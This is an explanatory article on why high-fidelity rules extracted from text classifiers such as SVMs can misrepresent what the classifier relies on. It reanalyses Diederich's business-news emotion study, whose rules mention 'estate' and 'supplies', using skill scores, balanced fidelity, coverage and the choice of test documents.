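# Why high-fidelity extracted rules can still fail to explain what a text classifier relies on

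## What are extracted rules, and what are they meant to explain?

Rule extraction is a family of machine-learning methods that turn an opaque classifier into a short list of if-then rules. The rules are a *surrogate*, a simpler model that copies the decisions of another model. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant drew rules from a simple neural network. Researchers later extended the methods to support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They usually judge the rules by *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the rules and the classifier give the same label. High fidelity can lead people to treat the rules as an account of how the classifier works.

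*Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) describes a case that casts doubt on this reading. Rules extracted from an SVM for recognising emotion in business news mentioned property and supplies, but no emotion. *Sentiment Recognition by Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich and Dillon, 2009) discusses the same rules. The rules may have used different words from the classifier, or they may have matched the classifier accurately because it had itself learned to spot property news. A small invented example can help distinguish these two explanations.

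### From a sentence to a score

An SVM works on numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. Take the sentence "Estate agents regret that supplies of new estates outstrip demand." A preprocessing program drops function words such as "that" and "of" and cuts the other words to their *word stems*. "Estate" and "estates" both become "estat", and "supplies" becomes "suppli". Two of the eight remaining words are "estat", so its frequency is 2/8 = 0.25, while agent, regret, suppli, new, outstrip and demand each have a frequency of 0.125. These frequencies are called the *bag of words*. They don't record word order, so any reordering of the eight words gives the same seven numbers.

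A linear SVM then computes

f(x) = sign(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of frequencies, w holds one weight for each stem in the vocabulary, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of each frequency times its weight. A positive total gives one label and a negative total the other. Training chooses the weights so that the boundary, where the total is zero, has as wide a margin as possible on both sides, with a penalty for training documents that violate that margin. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues give the general form in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, an overview in the same 2008 volume as Diederich's chapter. In that form, a function φ first maps x into a space of more dimensions, whereas the linear SVM uses x unchanged.

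Suppose an SVM has learned to label articles as "regret" or "other", with a weight of +4 for estat, +2 for suppli, +2 for regret, −3 for profit, zero for every other stem, and b = −0.6. The sentence about estate agents scores

4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.125 − 0.6 = 0.9

and so gets the label "regret".

The label is right, but that doesn't show which words produced it. A classifier *relies* on a word or group of words if changing it, while the rest of the text stays fixed, changes the classifier's score or decision. Setting the frequency of "regret", the one word that expresses regret, to zero lowers the score to 0.65 but leaves the label unchanged. Setting "estat" to zero lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the label to "other". This SVM therefore relies on both stems for its score but, of the two, only on "estat" for its decision.

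A classifier with only four weights can be understood without extracted rules. Real text classifiers have far more, so *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) counts even linear models as black boxes when they use thousands of features. Reading only the largest weights explains little, because most words occur in few documents and the top-weighted words account for only a small fraction of the decisions. A rule list is meant to summarize the whole classifier.

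### Two routes to a rule list

*Pedagogical* extraction treats the classifier as a black box and learns rules from its outputs, while *decompositional* extraction derives rules from its parameters. The distinction comes from research on neural networks, where decompositional methods derive rules for each unit of the network and then combine them.

The pedagogical procedure that Diederich used has six steps:

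1. Divide the documents into at least two sets, A and B.
2. Train the SVM on set A, with the correct labels.
3. Run the SVM on set B and record the labels it gives.
4. Pair each document in B with the SVM's label for it.
5. Train a learner that produces readable output, such as a decision tree, on these pairs.
6. Read the rules off the tree.

The tree learner does not use the correct labels for set B. If the SVM misclassifies a cheerful property report as regretful, the tree learner receives "regret" as the label, because the aim is to copy the SVM, including its mistakes. Relabelling also makes the tree's task easier because, as Martens and colleagues point out, it removes noise. Where the original classes overlap, the SVM's boundary still cleanly separates the labels it assigns.

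A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. The learner chooses each test by comparing stems and thresholds to find the split that best sorts the labels. The popular program C4.5 measures disorder by entropy, −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₀ log₂ p₀, where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two labels in a group of documents. Entropy is 1 for an even mix and 0 when all the labels are the same. C4.5 favours the split that lowers entropy most, after a correction for splits with many branches. Each path from the top of the tree to an end point then becomes a rule, and each test along the path becomes an *antecedent*, a condition such as "the frequency of estat is above 0.15". The learner uses only the stem frequencies and the labels, not the SVM's weights, so it can choose any stem that sorts the labels well.

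A pedagogical method can also generate extra inputs and have the classifier label them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes a program, Trepan, that does this. Ordinary tree learners run short of data near the bottom of a tree, where few training examples arrive. Trepan generates more examples until it has at least 1,000 per split in the paper's experiments, and the network labels each new one.

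Glenn Fung and colleagues published a decompositional method for linear SVMs in 2005. As Martens and colleagues describe it, the method searches for the best box, for instance the one with the largest volume, that touches the SVM's boundary with one corner and lies wholly on one side of it. Each side of the box is a limit on a single input, so the box translates directly into a rule. The search then continues in the regions the box doesn't cover. This is a problem for text because every rule contains a condition on every input, so a vocabulary of several thousand stems would give rules with several thousand conditions.

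Methods that combine the two approaches are called "eclectic". In *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (2005), Barakat and Diederich took only the support vectors, the training examples that fix the position of the boundary. They replaced the correct labels with the SVM's predictions and trained a decision tree on the relabelled examples.

### Aims and criteria

Diederich takes the aims of rule extraction from work on neural networks. The main aim is to explain to users how the system reaches a decision. A close second is transparency, which means access to the system's internal states in a form that people can interpret unambiguously. Rules may also help with verification, because an engineer can compare them with a classifier's specification, although they cannot prove that the classifier meets it. Finally, rules could help with data exploration by revealing regularities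 that the classifier has picked up but nobody had noticed.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), proposed four criteria for the quality of the rules themselves, which Diederich and Zhou both restate:

- **Accuracy**: the rules classify new examples correctly.
- **Fidelity**: the rules reproduce the behaviour of the model they came from.
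- **Consistency**: rule sets from different training sessions give the same labels to new examples.
- **Comprehensibility**: the rule set is small, in the number of rules and of antecedents per rule.

Comprehensibility in this sense depends only on the number of rules and antecedents, so one rule with one antecedent gets the best possible score, whatever the word in it means.

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse, because both are percentages of matching labels on test documents. Write R(x) for the label that the rules give to document x, C(x) for the classifier's label and y(x) for the correct one. For N test documents,

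fidelity = (number of documents with R(x) = C(x)) / N

accuracy of the rules = (number of documents with R(x) = y(x)) / N

Suppose a tree grown on the invented SVM's answers produces one rule, "if estat is above 0.15, then regret; otherwise other". The table shows the results of applying the SVM and the rule to five new documents. The first document has the same frequencies as the sentence about estate agents.

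| Document | estat | suppli | regret | profit | SVM score | SVM label | Rule label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 | regret | regret | regret |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | other | other | regret |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | regret | regret | other |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.2 | other | other | other |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | regret | other | regret |

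The rule agrees with the SVM on documents 1 to 4, so its fidelity is 80%. It gives the correct label only to documents 1 and 4, so its accuracy is 40%. The SVM's accuracy is 60%. On documents 2 and 3 the rule repeats the SVM's errors, which raises its fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

Accuracy and fidelity also differ on real data, and either can be higher. Craven and Shavlik's trees had 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity on a heart-disease data set, but 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity on a set of DNA sequences. On Barakat and Diederich's heart-disease test set, the extracted rules were more accurate than the SVM they came from (82.5% against 74%), with a fidelity of 88%. When there are two possible labels and the rules and the classifier disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their accuracies can therefore differ by no more than the share of disagreements, here 12 percentage points, and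 must be equal at 100% fidelity.

Zhou argues that the 1995 criteria mix two goals, building a readable model that predicts well and understanding a particular classifier. For the first goal, accuracy matters and fidelity can be ignored. The emotion rules serve the second goal, which requires fidelity. Someone pursuing it should be uneasy if the rules are more accurate than the classifier, because they then describe something other than how it works.

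### The surrogate gap and the concept gap

Document 3 in the table is an article about estates that expresses no regret, but the SVM labels it "regret". The rule gives the reason fairly accurately, since it contains "estat", the stem with the largest weight. The problem is in the classifier. The *labelled concept* is what the class label is supposed to stand for, in this case regret. The *concept gap* is the difference between the words the classifier relies on and the words that express the labelled concept. "Estat" is a *topical word*, which means it shows what a text is about but does not express the labelled concept.

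Another invented SVM has a weight of +8 on "regret", zero on everything else, and b = −0.6, so it relies only on the word one would hope for. Suppose set B contains ten articles. In five of them, estate agents express regret, and the stems "estat" and "regret" each have a frequency of at least 0.1. The other five are about banks and contain neither stem. The SVM labels the first five "regret" and the rest "other". Splitting on either stem separates these labels perfectly, lowering the entropy from 1 to 0. The tree learner has to keep one of the two, and if it keeps "estat", the rule is "if estat is above 0, then regret", with a fidelity of 100% on these articles.

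But the SVM does not use that stem. Deleting "estate" from one of the articles, while keeping the other frequencies the same, flips the rule's label without changing the SVM's score. If "regret" is deleted instead, only the SVM's label flips. The *surrogate gap* is the difference between the words in the rules and the words the classifier relies on.

In both cases, a reader who sees only the rules finds rules about property where there should be rules about regret. The two gaps can occur together, but they need different repairs. A concept gap calls for different training data or a different classifier, and better rules would only show the gap more clearly. With a surrogate gap, the classifier may be fine and the rules need replacing. The gaps also need different kinds of evidence. Changing words and watching the score can show what the classifier relies on, but a person has to judge whether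 a word expresses regret.

Fidelity cannot distinguish these cases because it compares only the labels R(x) and C(x), not the words used to produce them. Comparing outputs is still a common way to evaluate surrogates, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which lists 34 references for it, the earliest from 1995. Martens and colleagues suggest that users who find the rules and their fidelity satisfactory might decide that the SVM "has been sufficiently explained". *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning about decision trees, relies on the assumption of high fidelity whenever a tree stands in for a black box.

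*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes an "internal" fidelity, an idea close to the surrogate gap. One can estimate it by comparing the feature importance rankings of the surrogate and the original model, but the paper describes it as notably hard to assess.

A stricter standard than a fidelity percentage requires the surrogate to give the same label as the classifier on every possible input. In 2020, Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed how to build a single tree that meets this standard for models that combine many decision trees, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes. Changing a word would then flip the surrogate's label exactly when it flipped the classifier's. An ordinary fidelity score covers only the documents in the test set, and none of the ten articles above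 mentioned estates without also mentioning regret.

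## What happened when rules were extracted from an SVM trained to recognise emotion?

The invented SVMs had so few weights that it was easy to see which words they relied on, but the SVM in the 2008 case used up to 6,484 stems. It was one of several that Diederich and five colleagues trained to sort 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf by emotion, topic or author. In May 2009, Diederich and Dillon presented the emotion experiment again at a computer games conference in Singapore. They reported the same articles, rules and SVM results, but interpreted one of the words differently.

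### Labels made from word lists

Human readers could have judged which articles expressed an emotion, but neither publication describes any such judging. Instead, the researchers made the labels from the articles' own words, in three steps:

1. Make a ranked list of the words in each article, leaving out those on an edited list of the 6,500 most common words in spoken English.
2. Sort the word lists into clusters.
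3. Pick out the words that are frequent within a cluster.

The clustering method fits a statistical model to each cluster. It treats two clusters as close if one model for both fits the data almost as well as two separate models. It keeps merging clusters until it meets a stopping criterion, so the researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters.

This procedure produced four emotion categories ("boom", "confident", "regret" and "demand") and four topic categories ("asian economy", "oil price", "stock" and "gas"). For each category, the researchers labelled every article as belonging to it or not.

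Two of the four emotions, "boom" and "demand", are economic terms, and an article can report a boom or demand without expressing any feeling. "Confident" and "regret" do name states of mind, but the procedure found them the same way, as frequent words in a cluster.

Neither publication explains how a word such as "regret" then became the label of a particular article. An article may have got the label because it contained the word, or because it belonged to a cluster in which the word was frequent. The second method could easily mislabel articles. If 12 of the 20 articles in a cluster about Dubai property contained "regret", the other eight would also get that label because they share the vocabulary of property news. The first method could mislabel articles too, since a company may "regret" a delay as a formality.

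Step 1 probably made the clusters more likely to reflect subjects, because once the common words of spoken English are removed, much of what remains in a business article is names and technical terms. The researchers edited the list of common words, and some with emotional or topical content stayed in the text, but the clustering method could not distinguish emotional content from topical content.

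Using human labels instead would have been difficult. Diederich and Dillon mention an earlier project in which researchers sorted documents into ten emotions by hand and often disagreed with one another. They also cite a study of financial news by Ann Devitt and Khurshid Ahmad, in which raters agreed little even on how positive or negative a text was. Labelling is hard partly because an article can express an emotion or provoke one in its readers. A neutral report of falling rents, for instance, expresses no regret but might cause a landlord to feel it. Diederich and Dillon insist on this distinction, but clusters of word lists cannot capture it.

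### Deleting the label words

Before training the SVMs, the researchers deleted the authors' names and the words they had used to identify topics and emotions. Otherwise, if an article was labelled "regret" because it contained the word "regret", an SVM could get a perfect but worthless score just by detecting that word.

Because the deletion removed the stem "regret" from the vocabulary, neither the SVM nor the rules could use it. This experiment therefore could not have produced the invented SVM with a weight of +8 on "regret". Other words that express regret, such as "disappointed" or "unfortunately", may have remained. It is unclear how many, because the researchers may have deleted only the four category names or all the words that had marked out the emotion clusters. If the rules contain no emotion words, that may be partly because the most obvious ones had already been deleted.

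The researchers also converted all letters to lower case, dropped any word with a hyphen or another non-letter character, removed function words, reduced the remaining words to their stems and discarded words that occurred only once.

### The SVM's results

Diederich reports that two of the four emotion SVMs performed relatively poorly. The SVM he chose for rule extraction did better, with an error of 8.6%, a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 70%. These figures come from leave-one-out cross-validation, which means training the SVM on all the articles except one, testing it on that one and repeating this for every article.

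The error is the share of articles that get the wrong label. *Precision* is the share of articles the SVM labels with the target emotion that carry that label in the data. *Recall* is the share of articles with the target label that the SVM finds. This SVM was nearly always right when it assigned the target emotion, but it missed three in ten of the articles with that label.

We can also use the three figures to estimate p, the share of articles that carry the target label. The SVM finds 0.7p and misses 0.3p. With a precision of 94.9%, its false alarms come to 0.7p × (1/0.949 − 1), or about 0.038p. The total error is then about 0.338p, and since this equals 0.086, p is about 0.25.

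So about a quarter of the articles had the target label. If the figures refer to the 734 articles used to train this SVM, it found 131 of about 187 target articles and missed 56, with seven false alarms. A classifier that labelled every article "other" would have an error of about 25%, so the SVM had clearly learned something.

Diederich also reports an area under the ROC curve of .86. The SVM gives an article the target label if its score reaches a cut-off, normally zero. Lowering the cut-off finds more target articles but also wrongly flags more of the others. The ROC curve plots the share of target articles found against the share of other articles wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen target article scores higher than a randomly chosen other article, so it is .5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The .86 is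 for a second SVM, trained on all 914 articles, which is similar to the one the rules were extracted from but not the same.

All four figures compare the SVM with the labels from the clustering. Both the labels and the SVM's predictions are based on the words in the articles. Good results therefore show that the categories can be recognised from the remaining vocabulary. The results would be just as good if the "regret" category were really property news.

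### Four rules about estates

Diederich followed the pedagogical procedure, with 120 articles as set B. The tree learner, See5 (a successor of C4.5), received only the 200 most frequent stems. The SVM had assigned the target emotion to eight of the 120 articles, whereas the precision and recall reported above would imply about 23 if the mix of articles were the same. Either the 120 articles differed from those used in training, or the SVM performed differently on articles it had not seen.

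See5 produced these rules, which disagreed with the SVM on 1.7% of the 120 articles:

1. If suppli > 0 and estat > 0.032, then target emotion.
2. If close > 0.02 and estat > 0.032, then target emotion.
3. If estat ≤ 0.032, then other emotion.
4. If estat > 0.032, then other emotion.

If no rule applies, the default is "other emotion". The default is never used here, because rules 3 and 4 together cover every possible value of "estat".

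The threshold of 0.032 for "estate" is probably not a plain share of the words in an article. One of the rules from the topic experiment requires a value above 0.336 for "dollar", and that word doesn't make up a third of any ordinary article. A common alternative is to divide each count by the square root of the sum of all the squared counts. In an article with 100 different stems that each occur once, every stem would then have a value of 0.1, so a single mention of "estate" would pass the threshold.

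Rules 1 and 4 seem to contradict each other. An article with "estate" and "supplies" meets the conditions of both, yet rule 1 gives it the target emotion and rule 4 does not. According to the tutorial *See5*, the program settles such conflicts by adding up the confidence values of the applicable rules for each class and choosing the class with the larger total.

The confidence values in the tutorial fit the formula

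confidence = (n − m + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of training examples that meet the rule's conditions and m is the number of these that the rule labels wrongly. *C5.0*, the tutorial for a sister program, has an example from thyroid medicine with the same kind of overlap. A broad rule assigns one diagnosis to every patient with a raised level of the hormone TSH. It covers 270 patients and is wrong about 116, so its confidence is 155/272 = 0.57. A narrower rule adds a second condition and assigns a different diagnosis. It covers 63 patients and is wrong about six, which gives 58/65 = 0.89. When a patient meets the conditions of both and no other rule applies, the narrower rule wins.

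The emotion rules very likely work in the same way, although Diederich printed them without their confidence values. Suppose 20 of the 120 articles exceed the threshold for "estat", and seven of these have the target label. Rule 4 would be right about the other 13, with a confidence of 14/22 = 0.64. If rule 1 covered five articles and was right about all of them, its confidence would be 6/7 = 0.86. An article with both "estate" and "supplies" would then get the target emotion, because rule 1 has the higher confidence. If the article contained neither "supplies" nor "close", only rule 4 would apply, and the label would be "other".

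"Estat" is therefore necessary for the target emotion but not sufficient. The rules assign that emotion to property articles that also contain a form of "supply" or "close", and label every other article "other".

Diederich was struck that "none of the antecedents express emotion in any way at all". The rules do well on the 1995 criterion of comprehensibility, because there are only four of them, with six antecedents and three different stems. He therefore proposed an additional criterion, *semantic comprehensibility*, which requires that rules make sense to a user as an explanation. He did not define it formally, but he reported that the rules in his study did not meet it.

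### The topic and authorship experiments

Diederich also extracted rules from a topic SVM and an authorship SVM, and the table compares them with the emotion rules. In the topic and authorship experiments, See5 learned from the SVM's labels for the same articles the SVM was trained on, so its agreement with the SVM cannot be compared with its agreement in the emotion experiment.

| Experiment | SVM performance | Number of rules | Stems in the rules for the target class |
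|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Error 8.6%, precision 94.9%, recall 70% | 4 | suppli, close, estat |
| Topic | Overall similar to the emotion SVMs | 11 | exchang, valu, share, investor, advanc, market, fed |
| Authorship | Error below 2%, precision 100%, recall 70–97% across four authors | 7 | interest, percent, product, us, price, compani, set, market, number |

The topic rules make sense. An article belongs to the target topic if, for example, "share" is frequent, or if "investor" and "advanc" are both frequent. Articles with a lot of "dollar" or "sterl" belong elsewhere, as do articles with a lot of "properti" and little "share". Diederich doesn't name the target topic, but of the four categories only "stock" fits these words well. One less successful rule has eleven conditions, each of which sets an upper limit on how often a stem appears, from "oil" to "jordan", and it is hard to see what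 the articles that meet all of them have in common.

This experiment helps with interpreting the emotion rules. The researchers deleted the topic words as well as the emotion words, so rules for the topic "stock" could not include the word "stock". They included the related words "share", "exchange" and "investor" instead. Deleting the label word therefore does not prevent rules from expressing the labelled concept, provided that the concept has other common words.

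The comparison has limits. Stock-market news almost always contains words such as "share" and "market", whereas an article may express regret in a single phrase. Words for regret are also more varied and less frequent in business news, so few were probably among the 200 stems that See5 could use. The emotion rules also had to come from just eight positive examples.

The authorship rules are harder to judge. One assigns an article to the target author if "number" is frequent and "market" is not. Another requires "us" to be absent, "price" and "compani" to be rare, and "set" to be frequent. Diederich asks whether these rules capture the author's style or a preferred subject, such as the US stock market. An SVM trained to recognise an author can end up detecting topics if the author keeps writing about the same ones.

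The rules alone don't show whether the stem "us" reflects subject or style. Diederich does not name the stemming program, but stems such as "monei" for "money" fit the widely used Porter algorithm, published in 1980. Its rules, as given in Snowball's *The Porter stemming algorithm*, also reduce the verb "use" to "us". Because the text was converted to lower case, the antecedent could therefore refer to the United States, which would indicate subject, or to a fondness for the word "use", which would indicate style. In either case, the target author's articles tend to lack the stem, so the author is unlikely to specialise in the US stock market.

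Removing the function words from the texts biased the experiment towards subject matter. How often an author writes "the" or "but" depends less on the subject than the use of "price" does, and Diederich notes that such frequencies are relevant to identifying authors. Earlier work suggests that SVMs can recognise authors largely by style. As Diederich and Dillon recount, Diederich and three colleagues applied SVMs to a German newspaper in 2003. Using full words, the SVMs found the target author in 60–80% of cases and rejected other authors almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced much of the content with counts of grammatical tags and word-form patterns, performance fell only slightly. The Gulf experiment included no such comparison for authors or emotions.

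### Oil supplies or too many houses?

A rule with the antecedent "suppli > 0" does not show what was being supplied. In 2008, Diederich wrote that the stem came from "supplies" or "suppliers" and that the articles used it in the context of oil supplies. "Estat" came from "estate", which occurred 362 times in the articles, nearly always in "real estate". He connected this term with the construction boom in Dubai at the time.

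In 2009, Diederich and Dillon interpreted the same rule as being about property alone. They said the method had discovered regret in the real estate market caused by an oversupply. This is the only place where either publication identifies the target emotion as regret, since the 2008 chapter refers only to a "target emotion".

The later interpretation is more satisfying because it connects two unrelated nouns to each other and to a feeling, but the rule doesn't contain that connection. If the researchers used Porter's method, "supply" and "supplies" would become "suppli", but "oversupply", the word that would best support the 2009 interpretation, would become "oversuppli" and not count towards "suppli". The hyphenated form "over-supply" would have disappeared during preparation. The rule could still count "supply" in a phrase such as "excess supply of apartments".

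The dates also make the second reading doubtful. Diederich signed the preface to the 2008 book in July 2007, so the articles must be older than the Dubai property crash. Prices there peaked in 2008 and then fell by about half, according to Dawn's *Dubai property roller coaster market slowdown compels investors to proceed with caution*. MEED's *Hidden benefits of falling housing prices in Emirates* reported that residential occupancy in the emirate had dropped from 93% in mid-2008 to about 74% by March 2009, two months before the Singapore conference. Anyone reading the rule at that time would naturally have thought of an oversupply of housing, but the articles were written during the boom. Some of them may have warned of too much building, but Diederich had looked at how they used the word and found that it referred to oil.

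If the articles date from a construction boom, property words would fit the category "boom" at least as well as "regret", and the rules would look much less strange if "boom" were the target. The 2009 paper suggests that the target was "regret", and nothing in the 2008 chapter contradicts this, but someone who read only the chapter could not tell which of the four labels the rules were meant to explain.

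### The explanations that remain open

A surrogate gap could explain the rules. The SVM had access to thousands of stems that See5 lacked, and it may have given large weights to words such as "disappointed" or "unfortunately". If these words tended to appear in articles about property, See5 could have used "estat" as a substitute for them. The SVM would then recognise emotion better than its rules suggest.

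A concept gap is equally possible. Property news may have often expressed regret when the articles appeared, and the SVM may have learned to detect property news instead of regret. The labels could then be correct and the rules a fair description of the SVM. Like the first invented SVM, this one would miss regret about other subjects and detect it in property news that expressed none.

Faulty labels would also lead to a concept gap, but for a different reason. If the clustering put property articles together and "regret" happened to be a frequent word among them, the SVM's reliance on "estat" would fit the labels, but the labels would be a poor guide to regret. Replacing the SVM with a more accurate classifier would not help, since it would only reproduce the same faulty labels more closely.

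These explanations can be true together. Suppose the clustering put property articles in a category named "regret", the SVM recognised them mainly by "mortgage" and "tenant", and the tree learner picked "estat" and "suppli". The labels would then be faulty, the SVM would rely on topical words, and the rules would contain different topical words from those the SVM used.

Neither publication includes the SVM's weights or any of the articles, and neither reports how the SVM's score changed when a word was removed, so the published results cannot show whether the SVM relied on "estat". The evidence that the labels were flawed is stronger, because it comes from how the researchers made them and doesn't depend on what the SVM learned. The labelling procedure counted "boom" and "demand" as emotions, so it did not separate emotion from business news, and its labels gave the SVM little basis for learning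 to separate them.

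## What does a high fidelity score show?

The four emotion rules gave the same label as the SVM on 118 of the 120 articles in set B, a fidelity of 98.3%. But the SVM assigned the target emotion to only eight of those articles, so a rule that ignored the text and always answered "other emotion" would have agreed with it on the other 112, or 93.3%.

Diederich also reports a much worse result from tenfold cross-validation, in which each round holds out a tenth of the articles and grows a new tree on the rest. The trees disagreed with the SVM on 13.3% of the articles, or 16 of the 120, and got practically all the positive ones wrong. Their fidelity of 86.7% is lower than that of the constant answer.

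A skill score makes this comparison explicit. Let F be the fidelity of the rules and F₀ the fidelity of a constant rule that gives every document the classifier's most common label. Then

skill = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Skill is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for rules that do no better than the constant rule, and negative for rules that do worse. For the emotion rules,

on the articles used for fitting: (118 − 112) / (120 − 112) = 0.75

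in cross-validation: (104 − 112) / (120 − 112) = −1

A skill of −1 means that the trees disagreed with the SVM twice as often as the constant rule did. This result comes from the ten cross-validation trees, each grown on about 108 articles, not from the four printed rules. Diederich reports no test of the printed rules on other articles, so this result is the best available guide to how they would have done. It is only a rough guide, because with eight positives a single extra disagreement lowers the skill by 0.125.

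This formula is a special case of a measure that *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines for classifiers that give probabilities. Burger divides the average squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the classifier's by the same average for a reference predictor, then subtracts the result from 1. If the outputs are labels coded 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, which gives the formula above.

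Diederich called the 1.7% a "learning error" rather than presenting the 98.3% as a fidelity result, and his summary table lists fidelity as "Not tested". The same table gives the rules an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 66% and a recall of 90%, which together imply that the rules assigned the target emotion to about 24% of the documents. Of the 120 articles, the SVM assigned the emotion to eight, and the printed rules disagreed with the SVM on two, so the rules can have assigned it to at most ten, or about 8%. The table's figures must therefore come from other documents or other rules.

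The constant rule also casts doubt on a check by Diederich. He trained neural networks on the data used for rule extraction, found that "estat" ranked among the networks' most important inputs, and took this as confirmation of the rules. One of these networks had an accuracy of 90.5%. If its test articles had the same mix of labels as the 120, always answering "other emotion" would have been more accurate.

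### Rare classes

Skill is one remedy when the classifier rarely gives one of the labels. Another is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, as Moradi and Samwald did in 2021 for unbalanced data, according to *Unifying VXAI*. The average of the two results is called *balanced fidelity*. A constant rule always scores 50% on it, because it agrees with the classifier on every document in one class and none in the other.

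If the cross-validated trees missed all eight positives, the other eight disagreements would be false alarms among the remaining 112 articles. Fidelity would then be 0% for the target emotion and 92.9% for "other emotion", giving a balanced fidelity of 46.4%, slightly below the 50% of a constant rule.

Balanced fidelity on the articles used for fitting was 87.5% if both disagreements were missed positives and 99.1% if both were false alarms, but Diederich does not report which kind they were. The overall score is 98.3% either way.

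### Documents used for fitting

Some of a tree learner's choices reflect coincidences, which are easy to find with 200 stems and eight positive articles. When the tree is tested on the documents used to fit it, these coincidences count as successes. After ten rounds of *boosting*, in which each new tree gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, Diederich's trees matched the SVM on all 120 articles. That raises the skill to 1, but it doesn't show how well the trees would match the SVM on new articles.

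Bologna and Hayashi (2018), in *A Rule Extraction Study from SVM on Sentiment Analysis*, offer a larger test. They knew of only one other study of this kind on sentiment data, the emotion study. They trained linear SVMs to separate positive from negative film reviews based only on whether each of thousands of words occurred. They then converted each SVM into a network that cuts every input at known values and built rules from those cuts. Each condition in a rule requires a word to be present or absent.

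The method guarantees a fidelity of 100% on the training reviews. Bologna and Hayashi measured fidelity on new reviews using tenfold cross-validation on two collections. The table's figures for accuracy, fidelity and rules are averages over the ten runs.

| | Long reviews | Short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 2,000 | 10,662 |
| Average length in words | 787 | 21 |
| Words in the vocabulary | 14,992 | 4,463 |
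| Fidelity on training reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity on held-out reviews | 86.5% | 93.8% |
| Held-out reviews that no rule covered | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy of the SVM | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 78.3% | 74.3% |
| Number of rules | 250.4 | 919.8 |
| Conditions per rule | 8.0 | 10.6 |

The held-out fidelity for long reviews is almost the same as the 86.7% for the emotion trees, but a constant rule would probably do much worse on the reviews. Half of the film reviews are positive, so a constant rule would score about 50% if the SVM's labels were also split about evenly. The skill would then be about 0.73 for long reviews and 0.88 for short ones, compared with −1 for the emotion trees.

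The remedy is to report fidelity only for documents not used to fit the rules. High scores on such documents can require many rules. When Bologna and Hayashi extracted rules from 30% of the long training reviews, they got 90.7 rules on average and a held-out fidelity of 84.3%. Using all the training reviews raised fidelity by only 2.2 percentage points but took about 160 more rules.

### Documents that no rule covers

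Some of the held-out film reviews didn't meet the conditions of any rule. For these, Bologna and Hayashi used the SVM's own label, which agrees with the SVM by definition. These reviews therefore raise the fidelity score even though the rules don't explain them.

In an extreme case, rules might cover only half the documents and match the classifier on 80% of those. If the classifier labelled the other half itself, the reported fidelity would be 90%.

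Excluding the uncovered reviews slightly lowers the fidelity of the film-review rules, from 86.5% to 86.0% for long reviews and from 93.8% to 93.7% for short ones. The effect is larger for smaller rule sets. Rules extracted from only 5% of the long training reviews leave 9.4% of the held-out reviews uncovered, and excluding those lowers fidelity from 76.0% to 73.5%. The emotion rules are unaffected because together they cover every possible article.

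The remedy is to report *coverage*, the share of documents to which at least one rule applies, and to calculate fidelity on those documents alone. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats coverage as a third aim alongside fidelity and simplicity. It studies surrogates that copy a classifier only in a region around one input. Shrinking the region generally allowed a simpler surrogate or higher fidelity, but the surrogate then described less of the classifier's behaviour. In one example, a feature had a positive weight in a surrogate for a large region but a negative weight in surrogates for smaller regions.

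### The choice of test documents

The fidelity score depends on which documents it is measured on, even when they are new and the rules fully cover them. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines fidelity only relative to a set of examples or a probability distribution over them.

The choice of negative examples can greatly affect a fidelity score. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) copied an image classifier's decisions with simple surrogates based only on recurring parts of an image, such as the wheels and windows of a school bus. With random images as negatives, balanced fidelity averaged about 99% for their three main classes. When the negatives came from the five classes closest to the target in the network's final layer, it fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses.

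Random images are easy to reject because few of them look like a bus. The surrogate's "wheels" component appeared in fewer than 1% of the random negatives, but in 78% of the negatives that showed road vehicles. A surrogate could score well on the random images by detecting wheels, even if the network relied on other features.

Burger found a similar problem in surrogates that explain single decisions. He trained a small neural network to separate two groups of points on a plane and picked 50 points where it scored the two groups almost equally. Around each one he drew 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels for them, and tested it on another 4,500. The surrogates' average skill was 0.742 over all the test points but 0.258 over those close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so the poor fit there barely affected the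 overall score.

The choice is harder when a surrogate's decisions determine which cases it receives next. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) discusses decision trees that copied car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the programs on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One likely reason is that a tree's small errors can put the car in situations that the original program never gets into, so the test set doesn't include them.

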